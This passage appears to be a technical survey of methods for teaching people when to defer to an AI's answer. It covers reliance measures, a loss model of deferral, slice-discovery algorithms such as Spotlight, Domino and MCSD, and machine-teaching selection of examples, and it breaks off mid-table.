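# Teaching users where an AI errs: examples, learned rules and written descriptions of behavior

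## What users need to know about an AI's errors

Many people now make decisions with an AI's answer in front of them. For example, a pathologist may grade a biopsy with a model's grade on the screen, and a moderator may judge a post that a classifier has flagged. The person usually makes the final decision, so an AI's error leads to a wrong decision only if the person accepts it. Researchers in machine learning and human-computer interaction have tried to help users accept fewer of these errors by teaching which kinds of cases the AI tends to get wrong. They teach with selected examples, rules in plain language, or short written descriptions of how the AI behaves. Training of this sort before the work begins is called onboarding.

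Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, asked participants whether blurred photographs taken from inside a car showed a traffic light. A detection model also gave an answer and drew a box around any light it found. On average, the model was right on 78% of images and people on 72%. The model's accuracy was 90% on images with more than five lights, 86% on images with none, and 62% on images with one to four. If people's accuracy on that last group is close to their overall average, they would do better there without the model, but someone who knows only the two averages has good reason to take the model's answer every time.

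A driver who could count the lights would not need the model, but the driver can still use a consequence of the weakness. Because the detector misses lights when there are few of them, there is more reason to doubt it when it reports none. About half the images contained a light, and on that split the figures imply that the answer "light" was right roughly 83% of the time and "no light" roughly 74%, hardly better than people managed overall. Users need to know that a weakness exists and also be able to recognize, when deciding, that it applies to the case in front of them.

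A failure region is a group of similar cases on which the AI errs much more often than it does overall. A failure pattern is a description in words of what those cases have in common.

### Reliance, and when it is appropriate

Reliance means using the AI's answer as one's own. It is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude, and people sometimes have to rely on a system they distrust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance objectively and found that researchers still define and measure appropriate reliance in different ways. There is more agreement on the two kinds of inappropriate reliance. Overreliance is using the AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, connect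 these to the misuse and disuse of automation in Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology. The 2025 paper's example of overreliance is a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole, perhaps while knowing enough to have written it differently.

An experimenter can observe either failure by having participants answer, see the AI's advice, then answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it as overreliance when a participant switches from a right answer after seeing wrong advice, and as underreliance when a participant keeps a wrong answer after seeing right advice. When the first answer already matches the advice, the experimenter learns nothing about reliance, so a raw count of how often people agree with an AI is a poor measure of it.

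Scoring people's reliance on an AI case by case can be unfair, because nobody knows at the time whether a particular answer is wrong. If a detector is right nine times in ten on some kind of scene, a driver who always defers to it there will count as overreliant on the tenth, even though deferring was the better bet. A fairer standard counts reliance as appropriate when the AI's answer is more likely to be right than the person's own, and not otherwise. Some researchers also expect people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Knowing the AI's failure regions is not enough for this, because it improves users' odds on a kind of case but they still have to spot the exceptions within it.

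Users judge those odds from their mental model of the AI, meaning their beliefs about when it succeeds and when it fails. A good mental model can raise team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct when a person decides with the AI's help. The goal is complementarity, where team accuracy exceeds what either the person or the AI achieves alone. Experiments have often fallen short of this goal. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues summarize the earlier results as a conjecture that a human with an AI does no better than the better of the two alone.

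### The decision to defer

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, model the user's decision in two steps. The person sees the case and a message from the AI, typically its answer and perhaps an explanation. They first decide whether to defer, that is, to let the AI answer. If they defer, the AI's answer becomes the final one, and if they don't, they give their own. (A neighboring literature called "learning to defer" uses the word the other way round, for a machine that hands cases to a person.)

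The team's expected loss is then

L = E[ r · ℓ(a, y) + (1 − r) · ℓ(h, y) ]

Here *y* is the correct answer, *a* is the AI's answer, and *h* is the answer the person gives when not deferring. The variable *r* is 1 if the person defers on the case and 0 if not. The function ℓ gives the loss from an answer when the correct one is *y*. In its simplest version, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. E is the average over all the cases the team will meet. The first term covers the AI's losses on cases where the person deferred, and the second covers the person's losses on the rest. With the simplest loss, L is the team's error rate, and team accuracy is 1 − L.

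An example with invented figures shows how much the loss depends on *r*. Suppose the detector is right on 90% of one half of the images and 62% of the other half, while the person is right on 72% of both. A person who always defers gets a loss of 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.24, and a person who never defers gets 0.28. Deferring only on the first half gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.19. The team is then 81% accurate, compared with 76% for the AI alone and 72% for the person alone, even though neither the detector nor the person has improved.

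Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag keep the AI fixed and assume that the person's own skill is fixed too, because they have experts in mind. That leaves only *r*, their formal version of the mental model, to be taught. They also argue that the AI's message is not enough by itself. Suppose two AIs send the same message about the same case, but one is far less accurate in general. A person who responds only to the case and the message must treat the two AIs alike. To treat them differently, the person needs other knowledge about each AI, which has to come from a description or past experience.

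The two steps simplify what people do. A box drawn around a smudge, for example, may make someone look again and change their own answer. The two-step model allows for this, since the person's answer can depend on the message, but does not examine it. The 2023 traffic-light paper adds a third option, in which the person works out an answer with the AI, but leaves it for future work. Stakes also affect reliance, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe as depending on how likely users think the AI is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what they stand to gain or lose.

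### Why an average is not enough

A user who knows only the AI's average accuracy can still defer to it whenever their own chance of error on a case seems higher than the AI's average error rate. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag guess that people behave roughly this way before any teaching. The policy works tolerably well if the AI's errors are spread evenly across cases. It works badly when they cluster, and worst when they cluster on cases the person also finds hard, because those are the cases the person hands over to the AI.

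Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a model's predictions for prostate cancer. Besides the reasoning behind each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the model's known strengths and limitations, its medical point of view, and what its developers had optimized it for. They compared this to what they know about a colleague whose second opinion they seek, including the standards that colleague applies and how those fit with their own habits.

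When the Google team wrote training materials for the model, it found that overall measures such as precision and recall did not help. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) report in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* that pathologists could not turn these numbers into a strategy, partly because they did not know their own accuracy on the same kinds of case. The advice that users later called most useful was for pathologists who were unsure between grade group 1 and grade group 2 (the two mildest grades). If the assistant had chosen group 1, they should consider its answer carefully, because pathologists tend to grade such cases too high.

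Of 17 pathologists who gave feedback after a study with these materials, nine mentioned that strategy. With the AI's help, those nine graded 78% of cases correctly, and the other eight graded 72% correctly. Without the AI, the two groups scored 71% and 69%, a difference well within chance. The comparison is only suggestive, because the team made it after the fact and pathologists who remember advice may differ in other ways from those who forget it.

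### What an AI tends to do, and why it did this

The more familiar way to help users judge an AI is to explain each prediction as it arrives, for instance by highlighting the words or parts of an image that most influenced it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) distinguishes such explanations, which address *why* the AI produced a particular output, from descriptions of behavior, which address *what* patterns of output it tends to produce. Users can be given both. If an explanation let them check the answer outright, they would not need statistics about similar cases, but often it doesn't, or checking takes more effort than it seems worth.

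Without such a check, an explanation doesn't solve the user's actual problem, which is how to weigh the AI's answer against their own. It also cannot reflect what the user knows and the AI doesn't, such as a patient's history. An explanation that misrepresents how the model works may lead the user to think too highly of the model.

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, compared the two kinds of help directly. Their AI answered questions about photographs. It was bad at detailed counting, and it often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed. In one of the tasks, crowdworkers saw an image and a question and predicted whether the AI would answer correctly. Each worker was given a single question for 100 images, 50 for training and 50 for the test. Always predicting success would have scored 58%,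 and workers with no training scored 63%. Workers who learned after each training image whether the AI had been right scored about 13 percentage points higher on new images.

The researchers detected no benefit from explanations. They tested the AI's confidence in its top five answers and two kinds of map showing which parts of the image had mattered, with and without the feedback. When they tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there. The study is good evidence that people can quickly learn an AI's tendencies from examples. But the setting was narrow, since a worker who sees one question a hundred times has only a small set of tendencies to learn.

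### Why not fix the weakness instead?

Teaching drivers to compensate for a detector that misses lights when there are few can help, even if training it on more such images looks like a better use of developers' time. Cabrera and colleagues give several reasons why retraining is often not enough. Nobody can edit a neural network the way a programmer corrects a line of code. Practitioners in one interview study described fixing one problem only to see the model start failing in unrelated ways, and those in another study delayed or limited updates for fear of that. The data for a repair can be expensive, and some, such as speech in a wide range of accents, is hard to get at all. Meanwhile people keep using the flawed version, and they can work with it better if they know its flaws.

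Their last reason concerns updates that fix a model's errors. A user who has learned to overrule the old model on some kind of case may keep overruling the new one, which now gets those cases right. Cabrera and colleagues suggest releasing revised descriptions with each new version. That is sensible, but it makes the teaching approach more work, because any update can make an old lesson false, and somebody has to repeat the analysis and reach the users again each time.

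In practice, improving a model and informing its users both start with finding where it errs. Pathologists asked how the prostate model performed on particular subtypes and on damaged tissue, but the developers could not answer because they had labeled their images only by cancer grade. Finer labels seemed too expensive to collect just for materials to train users. Cai and colleagues recount that the team paid for them later, when the model had stopped improving and the developers wanted to find its typical errors. The team then used the same labels both to improve the model and to inform its users.

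### Find, describe, teach, test

Methods for teaching users about an AI's errors differ in many details but share four steps. The first is to find regions, or groups of cases, where the AI does unusually badly or where its accuracy differs most from the person's. Two common measures of a region are coverage, the share of all the AI's errors that fall inside it, and the error ratio, the number of wrong answers in it divided by the number of right ones. The second step is to describe each region so that a person can recognize it, preferably in few words, since Bansal and colleagues found in 2019 that people work best with AIs whose errors are predictable and simple to define. The third is to teach the regions, for example through cases chosen on the assumption that people judge a new case by the most similar ones they remember. The last is to test whether the user's final decisions improve.

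Teaching can fail at any step. An algorithm may find a group of errors that no short phrase captures, or a user may learn an accurate phrase and fail to notice when it applies. An evaluation therefore has to measure users' decisions. An early experiment with tutorials showed that users' opinions of the training are a poor substitute.

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes by writers who had only imagined their stay. A simple classifier did this with 86% accuracy. It treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake, plausibly because people who invent a visit name the city, while real guests name specific places. The researchers divided 480 crowdworkers into six groups. One group had no training, and the other five took a short tutorial with written guidelines, ten reviews with the telling words highlighted, or both.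 Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help.

Participants were about 60% accurate after the tutorials. Every tutorial group did better than the untrained group, but the difference was statistically significant only for the guidelines and for randomly chosen examples, so the algorithms for choosing better examples had no measurable benefit. Almost three quarters of the trained participants still called their tutorial useful, including around 90% of those who got both guidelines and examples. In a second experiment, some trained participants also saw highlights on each new review, colored by whether a word pointed to a fake or a genuine review. They reached about 70% accuracy, still well below the classifier's.

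The classifier happened to have judged all ten example reviews correctly, so participants could learn what it looked for but never saw it fail. Chandrasekaran and colleagues taught people to foresee failures, but left open whether this would help a team reach better decisions. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag cite both experiments and the pathologist interviews as earlier work, and their study addressed both gaps. They chose teaching examples by whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right, and then measured the answers people gave.

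## Finding the cases a model gets wrong

If every test case is labeled with the properties that matter, a developer can find a model's weak spots by computing its accuracy for each label and looking for low figures. Usually the right labels are missing, as they were for the prostate images that the Google team had labeled only by cancer grade. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a more dangerous example. Some models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays turned out to rely on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. Such models often miss collapsed lungs in X-rays without a drain, and those X-rays may come from patients nobody has treated yet. A hospital could discover this by sorting its X-rays by whether they show a drain, but somebody would first have to think of checking for drains.

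Slice discovery is the automatic search for failure regions ("slices") that nobody has labeled. It takes a set of cases with known correct answers and the model's outputs on them, and returns a handful of candidate regions. The cases should not come from the model's training data, because a modern network fits that data almost perfectly and makes few informative mistakes on it.

A group of cases needs to have a high error rate and be coherent, meaning that a person can see what its members have in common. A high error rate alone is easy to get, because putting all the errors in one group gives a rate of 100%. Most of the technical work goes into getting both properties together.

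### Searching by similarity

Nearly all of these methods rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents an image or a text as a point in a space where similar items lie close together. A neural network produces embeddings as a by-product in the last layer before its answer, but some networks exist mainly to produce them. CLIP, trained on 400 million images paired with text, places pictures and phrases in the same space, so a photo of a snowy street should lie near the words "a snowy street".

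Dividing the points into clusters of near neighbors and computing the model's error rate in each cluster can miss a region of failures. Plain clustering ignores errors when it draws the boundaries, so it may split the region among several clusters, where the surrounding successes lower the error rate. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that adding each case's loss to its embedding as one more number often fails to fix this, probably because the other numbers outweigh it.

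d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, gave up dividing the whole space and searched only for places where the loss is high. Their method gives each case a weight

k_i = max(1 − τ‖x_i − μ‖², 0)

where *x_i* is the embedding of case *i*, μ is the center of the spotlight, and τ controls how quickly the light fades with distance. An optimizer moves the center and adjusts τ to make the weighted average loss, Σ k_i ℓ_i / Σ k_i, as large as possible. The weights must add up to at least a minimum size *S*, since otherwise the spotlight would shrink onto the single worst case. The researchers set *S* to 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data. To find another region, they reduce the losses of the cases already lit and run the search again.

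On a model that guessed gender from photographs of faces, the first three spotlights picked out profile views, young children, and shadowed or obscured faces. On a model that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, the first spotlight picked out reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently called negative because it had trained only on English. By contrast, almost all the individual reviews with the highest loss had star ratings that contradicted their text, so the mistake was in the label. When d'Eon and colleagues compared the first spotlight with ordinary clusters, it had a higher average loss than any cluster on three of four datasets. On the fourth, two clusters had a higher average loss because they covered fewer cases.

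### Domino, step by step

Domino has three steps, which Eyuboglu and colleagues call embed, slice and describe. The first step embeds every case in a space shared with text. They used CLIP for photographs, and trained embeddings for X-rays and recordings of brain activity on examples paired with doctors' reports.

The slicing step assumes that each case belongs to one of 25 groups. Every group has its own location and spread in the embedding space, its own mix of correct answers, and its own mix of model answers. The algorithm then looks for the groups that make the data most probable, by maximizing

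Σ_i log Σ_j P(j) · P(z_i | j) · [P(y_i | j) · P(a_i | j)]^γ

Here *z_i* is the embedding of case *i*, *y_i* is the correct answer, *a_i* is the model's answer, and *P(j)* is the probability that a case belongs to group *j*. The exponent γ sets how much the answers count relative to the embedding. At γ = 0 the formula reduces to ordinary clustering. Raising γ produces groups whose members share a kind of error, but it may make the groups less coherent. The researchers used γ = 10. The model is mostly right in many of the 25 groups, so Domino keeps only those where the mix of model answers differs most from the mix of correct answers. For example, a group would rank high if nearly every X-ray in it showed a collapsed lung and the model reported hardly any.

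To describe a group, Domino averages the embeddings of its members and subtracts the average for their class, so that a group of misclassified birds doesn't get the description "bird". It then compares the result with a list of candidate phrases (10,000 for photographs) and returns the best match.

The Spotlight uses only the loss, which can be the same when a detector misses a traffic light and when it reports one that isn't there. Domino separates these two errors, which helps a driver who needs to know which of the detector's answers to doubt. But the Spotlight works on any task with a measurable loss, including predicting film ratings, while Domino needs a fixed set of classes.

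Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings, each with a model that did badly on a known group. They caused the weakness by making the group rare in the training data, by mislabeling many of its members, or by making the correct answer correlate with an irrelevant attribute. Domino found the known group in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its first phrase named the group in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the cause of the weakness. Rare groups were the hardest to find. For irrelevant attributes, sorting the cases by correct answer and model answer, without an embedding, sometimes worked better. The 36% may somewhat understate Domino's performance, since a trained model can have weaknesses that the researchers did not label, and finding one of those did not count as a success.

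### Stronger methods

Clustering makes groups coherent only indirectly. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, put coherence into the objective itself. Their method, MCSD, links each case to its nearest neighbors in the embedding space and then maximizes

Σ_i w_i ℓ_i + λ Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j q_ij

The weight *w_i*, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which case *i* belongs to the group, and *q_ij* is 1 if case *j* is among the nearest neighbors of case *i* and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards errors, the second rewards cases that are linked to each other, and λ sets the balance between the two. A cap on the total weight keeps the group small.

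Yu and colleagues compared four methods on 886 public settings from the Domino benchmark. The fourth, PlaneSpot, works with a two-dimensional version of the embeddings and was introduced in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022). The figures are the share of each method's ten most confident cases that belonged to the known group.

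| Method | Irrelevant attribute | Rare group | Mislabeled group |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

In their own experiments, Plumb and colleagues found PlaneSpot competitive with existing methods and often better, so rankings like this one depend a good deal on the test. *HiBug2 (2025)* argues that the methods are hard to compare fairly because their workflows differ so much, and calls for a standard benchmark.

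MCSD also found a weakness in a traffic-light detector. The images in its group were all taken at night, and the detector's average precision (a standard score for such models) was 57% on these images, compared with 69% overall. The detector scored lower on the Spotlight's group, at 46%, but that group was less coherent. A developer might find it difficult to choose between the two groups, but the night group is clearly better for teaching drivers.

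*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) uses a network that first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and computes its answer from those predictions. The method picks out the concepts that most influence the wrong answers, clusters the errors by the model's predictions of those concepts, and names each cluster after the concepts that most determine membership. In a task where land birds mostly appear against land and waterbirds against water, about 80% of its top ten cases came from the known failure groups, compared with 62% to 72% for Domino and at most 5% for the Spotlight on the same models. CB-SLICE also found a failure that nobody had planted, in which a model that added two handwritten digits kept reading a 3 on the right as a 2.

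Somebody has to supply the concepts and train a network of this kind, so the method doesn't help people who have to use an ordinary one. Konforti and colleagues did not include MCSD in their comparison, so it is hard to say which is better.

Several other methods start with written descriptions of possible failures. In *LADDER (2024)*, a language model suggests attributes whose absence might cause an image classifier to fail, and the method checks whether the error rate is higher on images without them. *GH-ESD (2025)* applies a similar procedure to models that locate objects in pictures. Each group found this way already has a description, which makes it easier to teach. But the search can only find groups that the language model suggests, whereas clustering may find some that nobody would have guessed.

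### Which groups are worth teaching

A search can return dozens of groups, and users will remember only a few. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, choose among them by coverage and error ratio. Let *W* be the set of test cases the model gets wrong, *C* the set it gets right, and *G* the set of all cases that fit some description. Then

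coverage(G) = |G ∩ W| / |W|

error ratio(G) = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|

where the bars count the cases in a set and ∩ means the cases that two sets share. Suppose a model misses 200 of 1,000 questions, and a group of 60 questions contains 30 of the misses. The coverage is 30/200, or 15%, and the error ratio is 30/30, or 1. An error ratio of 1 means that the model is wrong half the time, and a ratio of 0.5 means that it is wrong one time in three.

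Coverage alone favors broad groups. The set of all 1,000 questions has a coverage of 100%, but its error ratio is only 200/800, or 0.25, and it teaches users only that the model is sometimes wrong. Stringham and colleagues give "complex problem solving" as a description that might cover many errors and still be too broad to act on. If it fitted 500 of the questions and 140 of the misses, its coverage would be 70%, but a user who ignored the model on all 500 would reject 360 right answers to avoid 140 wrong ones. The low error ratio, 0.39, reflects this problem. A group of three questions that the model always misses has an unlimited error ratio but a coverage of only 1.5%, so users would rarely have a chance to apply the lesson.

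The right cutoff for the error ratio depends on the stakes. Stringham and colleagues used 0.5 in their analysis, but note that in medical diagnosis even a ratio of 0.33, one wrong answer in four, may deserve a warning.

Neither number accounts for how well people do on their own, which is a serious gap if the aim is better decisions. Take the group of 60 questions again, where the model gets 30 right. If people working alone would get 42 right, persuading users who always defer to the model to answer for themselves gains the team 12 correct answers. If people would get only 24 right, the same lesson loses 6. It can also be worth teaching users about a group where the model does no worse than usual, if people are excellent at it.

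The weaknesses that the Spotlight found differ in whether people can do better than the model. Anyone who reads Spanish can easily do better than a model that calls every Spanish review negative, but a face in deep shadow is hard for everyone. Whether a driver should overrule the detector at night depends on how well the driver can see the lights, which the detector's error rate doesn't measure.

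Slice discovery mostly leaves this out because it began as a tool for developers, who want to fix an error whether or not a person would also have made it. In the traffic-light paper, Mozannar and colleagues instead compare the person's loss with the AI's on each case, and their region search, IntegrAI, looks for neighborhoods where the same one usually does better. They also account for what people already do, by measuring the gain from a region as the team's loss under current habits minus its loss if people followed the new advice. If users already ignore the model on 50 of the 60 questions, only 10 are left to change, and the expected gain falls from 12 answers to about 2. The extra information is harder to get, because it requires one study of people working alone and another of people working with the AI before any training, while a developer running Domino needs neither study.

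### Whether people can read the groups

A folder of images isn't much use to a user until somebody describes what the images have in common, and that description has to match how the model behaves. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can write such descriptions.

The researchers trained a model to recognize objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they took four groups from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four of randomly chosen errors, for a total of 60 groups. The 15 participants were computer science students with some background in machine learning. Each looked at 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them. For every group, they saw 20 images with the errors marked, described where the model does badly, and selected the images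 that matched their description. Three people saw each group, which produced 180 descriptions.

To test the descriptions, the researchers then gathered photographs that fitted each one, whether or not the model had failed on them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on that kind of object in general. They found enough photographs to judge 136 of the 180 descriptions. Of these, 35% of those based on random errors were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

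Domino helped, but more than a quarter of the beliefs people formed from its groups were false by this standard, and people had no easy way to tell which. Participants found the algorithms' groups easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 images, compared with 9 for random errors. But the number of images that fitted did not predict whether a description was correct. When at least 15 images fitted, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups.

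Johnson and colleagues suspect that this follows from how the algorithms work. Suppose a model recognizes stop signs as well in snow as anywhere else. A search for errors may still return twenty snowy photographs the model got wrong and leave out the many it got right. Someone could accurately describe the twenty as snowy and wrongly conclude that the model does worse in snow.

The participants often disagreed, too. Three people described each group from the two algorithms, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups. For 30%, all three descriptions were different. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the study used only 15 students and five familiar objects, and radiologists looking at X-rays might do better or worse. But the study gives a good reason to check any description before teaching it, even one that seems to fit well.

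The check has to include the cases that the search left out. Coverage and error ratio already do, because *G* contains every case that fits the description, not just those the algorithm returned. Finding all of these cases by hand is slow. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, have a language model mark the cases in a dataset that meet any criterion a person writes down. People can also help while the groups are still forming. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, let an algorithm choose which errors to show an annotator, who judges whether they belong together. On several groups of misjudged toxic comments, 2% to 10% of the available group labels were enough for competitive accuracy.

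### Where the search breaks down

Some models' errors don't form groups large enough to be useful. Stringham and colleagues point out that when errors are scattered over many small types, there are too many patterns to remember and each is too specific to apply often. The clustering method in *VISLIX (2025)* treats isolated failures as noise. This keeps the groups clean, but users will still encounter those failures. If the groups a user has learned cover 40% of the errors, the user has no warning of the other 60%.

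The examples in a group may also have nearby embeddings without sharing anything a person can name. When d'Eon and colleagues ran the Spotlight on chest X-rays, they could make out groups of images with a letter "R" at the side or with very high contrast. They couldn't tell what the images in the remaining groups had in common or, since they weren't radiologists, whether there was anything to see. If a model has learned to classify birds by the background, its last layer will mostly represent backgrounds, so a search in that layer is unlikely to isolate a kind of bird. CLIP's embeddings don't depend on the model being examined, but they are likely to represent specialized images such as X-rays poorly. Automatic descriptions of a group can also be wrong. When Konforti and colleagues gave Domino's describing step a group of misclassified women, it attributed the errors to "man".

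Finally, no search can find a failure on cases that the test data doesn't contain. If developers test a detector only on photographs from a city without snow, it may fail in snow, and every method in this section would miss that. Rare cases are nearly as hard to find. If a kind of scene makes up one image in a thousand, a test set of 10,000 has about ten of them, but a spotlight of the recommended size covers the equivalent of at least 200 images. D'Eon and colleagues and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that their tools could give developers a false sense of security. The same could happen to users who learn a list of failure regions and assume it is complete, because they may then check the model's answers less carefully everywhere else.

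## Choosing examples that teach when to defer

A developer who knows where a model fails can teach users by showing them cases and how the model did on each. Users will look at perhaps ten cases out of thousands, so it matters which ones they see. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag treat choosing these cases as an optimization problem.

### Machine teaching

Their method draws on machine teaching, in which a teacher who already knows a rule has to find examples that will lead a particular learner to it. This is the reverse of machine learning, where an algorithm receives examples and has to find a rule that fits them. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a geologist who can tell kinds of rock apart but can't put that knowledge directly into a student's head, and so has to pick rock samples to show the student.

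Choosing examples well can greatly reduce the number a learner needs. Suppose a learner has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, where numbers below the threshold are negative and the rest are positive. A learner who sees randomly chosen numbers with their labels needs on the order of 1,000 examples. A learner who can ask for the label of any number needs about ten, because each answer halves the remaining interval. A teacher who knows the threshold needs to show only two examples, a negative just below it and a positive just above it.

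Two examples are enough only if the learner uses them as the teacher expects. Zhu and colleagues show this with a learner that fits a straight line through the origin. One point on the line teaches the right slope to a learner that fits the data as closely as it can. If the learner also pulls slopes toward zero, the same point teaches too shallow a slope, and the teacher has to move the point off the line to compensate. A teacher can work out this correction for a known algorithm but has to guess how people learn, and examples that are optimal under a bad guess may teach them little.

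Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, tried this on crowdworkers who had to recognize butterflies, an endangered woodpecker, or an invented species of insect. They assumed that a worker starts with some rule, keeps it while it fits the examples, and switches to another when an example contradicts it, favoring rules that have done well so far. For the butterflies, they estimated the possible rules from the answers of 60 earlier workers. Their algorithm then added examples one at a time, choosing whichever most weakened the wrong rules and giving more weight to rules that cause more mistakes.

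In all three tasks, taught workers made fewer errors on new images than untaught workers. The evidence that this teaching worked better than randomly chosen examples was weaker, with p-values of 0.05 for the insects and 0.07 for the woodpeckers. Random examples were also hard to beat in the hotel-review tutorials by Lai and colleagues.

### Examples that show what a model uses

Lai and colleagues took one of their selection algorithms from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced an explanation method called LIME. To explain one prediction, LIME makes many small changes to the case, such as deleting words, and records how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a simple formula to the results to give each word a weight for that prediction.

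A single explanation says little about the model as a whole, so Ribeiro and colleagues also choose a small set of cases to explain. Let *W_ij* be the size of the weight of word *j* in the explanation of case *i*. The overall importance of a word is *I_j* = √(Σ_i W_ij), and the score of a set of cases *V* is

c(V) = the sum of I_j over all words j that have a weight above zero in at least one case in V

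The algorithm adds whichever case raises the score most and stops when it reaches the number of cases a person is willing to read. A case adds nothing to the score if all its important words have already appeared in the chosen cases, so the set avoids repetition.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested this by asking crowdworkers to pick the better of two classifiers that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The first scored 94.0% on the usual test data and the second 88.6%, but the first had learned accidental clues, such as words from the posts' headers. On new web pages, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. People who read explanations of the classifiers' predictions on a few posts were good at picking the one that did better on the new pages, and they picked it more often when the algorithm had chosen the posts than when the posts were random.

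Such a set can teach someone a lot when they are deciding whether to use a model. It is less suited to someone who already has the model and must decide whether to defer on the next case. The score rewards covering the words the model relies on, so a set can score well without including any of the model's errors. The score also doesn't account for which cases the person can handle alone. And people may see the important words without understanding why they matter. In a preliminary study by Lai and colleagues, 12 students saw selected examples with the important words highlighted, and all 12 were confused about why those words counted. Seven coped by memorizing words such as "Chicago" and looking for them in new reviews.

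### A model of how people learn to defer

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag instead assume that people come to the AI with some habit of deferring to it, for instance whenever they feel unsure of their own answer. Each teaching example overrides that habit for similar cases. They base this on cognitive science research suggesting that people make complex decisions by recalling similar experiences.

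The model needs a measure of similarity, *K(z, z′)*, which is larger the more alike two cases are. Teaching example *i* consists of a case *z_i*, the right decision *r_i* for that case (1 to defer, 0 not to), and a cutoff γ_i. The example applies to every case whose similarity to *z_i* is above the cutoff. The researchers call γ_i a radius, although a higher cutoff means a smaller region. For a new case *z*, let *B(z)* be the set of teaching examples that apply to it. The person's decision is then

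r(z, a) = g₀(z, a), if B(z) is empty

r(z, a) = the decision with the larger total of K(z, z_i) over the examples in B(z), otherwise

where *g₀* is the prior habit and *a* is the AI's message. Suppose three examples apply to a new question. One has a similarity of 0.8 and taught the person not to defer, and two have a similarity of 0.5 and taught the person to defer. The totals are 0.8 against 1.0, so the person defers, even though the most similar example taught the opposite.

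To choose examples with this model, a developer needs the person's prior habit, how often the person errs on each kind of case, and which cases the person sees as similar. Records of past decisions may supply the error rates. The developer can measure the prior habit by testing people or, failing that, guess it. The researchers use distances between embeddings to measure similarity.

Similarity may be the weakest of these substitutes. An embedding of a paragraph mostly reflects its topic, while a reader may think two questions are alike because both ask for a date. People also set their own cutoff for how similar two questions must be to treat them alike, and nobody can observe it. Someone who sees the AI fail on a question about tulips might conclude that it is bad at tulips, at plants, or at science. The method can choose which region to teach, but it needs an additional way to convey that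 region to people.

### Adding one example at a time

Like slice discovery, the search begins with a set of test cases. For each case, the right decision is to defer if the person's expected loss is at least as high as the AI's. The teaching set *D* starts out empty. At each step, the algorithm tries every case with every cutoff that the data allows and adds the pair that leaves the lowest loss:

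(z, γ) = argmin L(D ∪ {(z_i, γ)})

Here *L* is the team's total loss if the person learns exactly what the model of the learner implies. At least a share α of the cases in the region must have the same right decision as the teaching example. At α = 1 the region has no exceptions, and at α = 0 the algorithm may use any region that lowers the loss.

An invented example shows one step. Take 12 questions, of which five are about flowers, three about chemistry and four about football. The AI always gets football right and the other two topics wrong. The person has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly but has a habit of always deferring, so the team starts with eight errors. Suppose also that two of the football questions happen to lie near the flower and chemistry questions in the embedding space. The algorithm could choose among these pairs:

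| Teaching example | Region | Lesson | Expected errors left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 5 flower questions | Answer yourself | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Chemistry | 3 chemistry questions | Answer yourself | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| Football | 4 football questions | Defer | 8.0 | 0 |
| Flowers | 5 flower, 3 chemistry and 2 football questions | Answer yourself | 3.0 | 5.0 |

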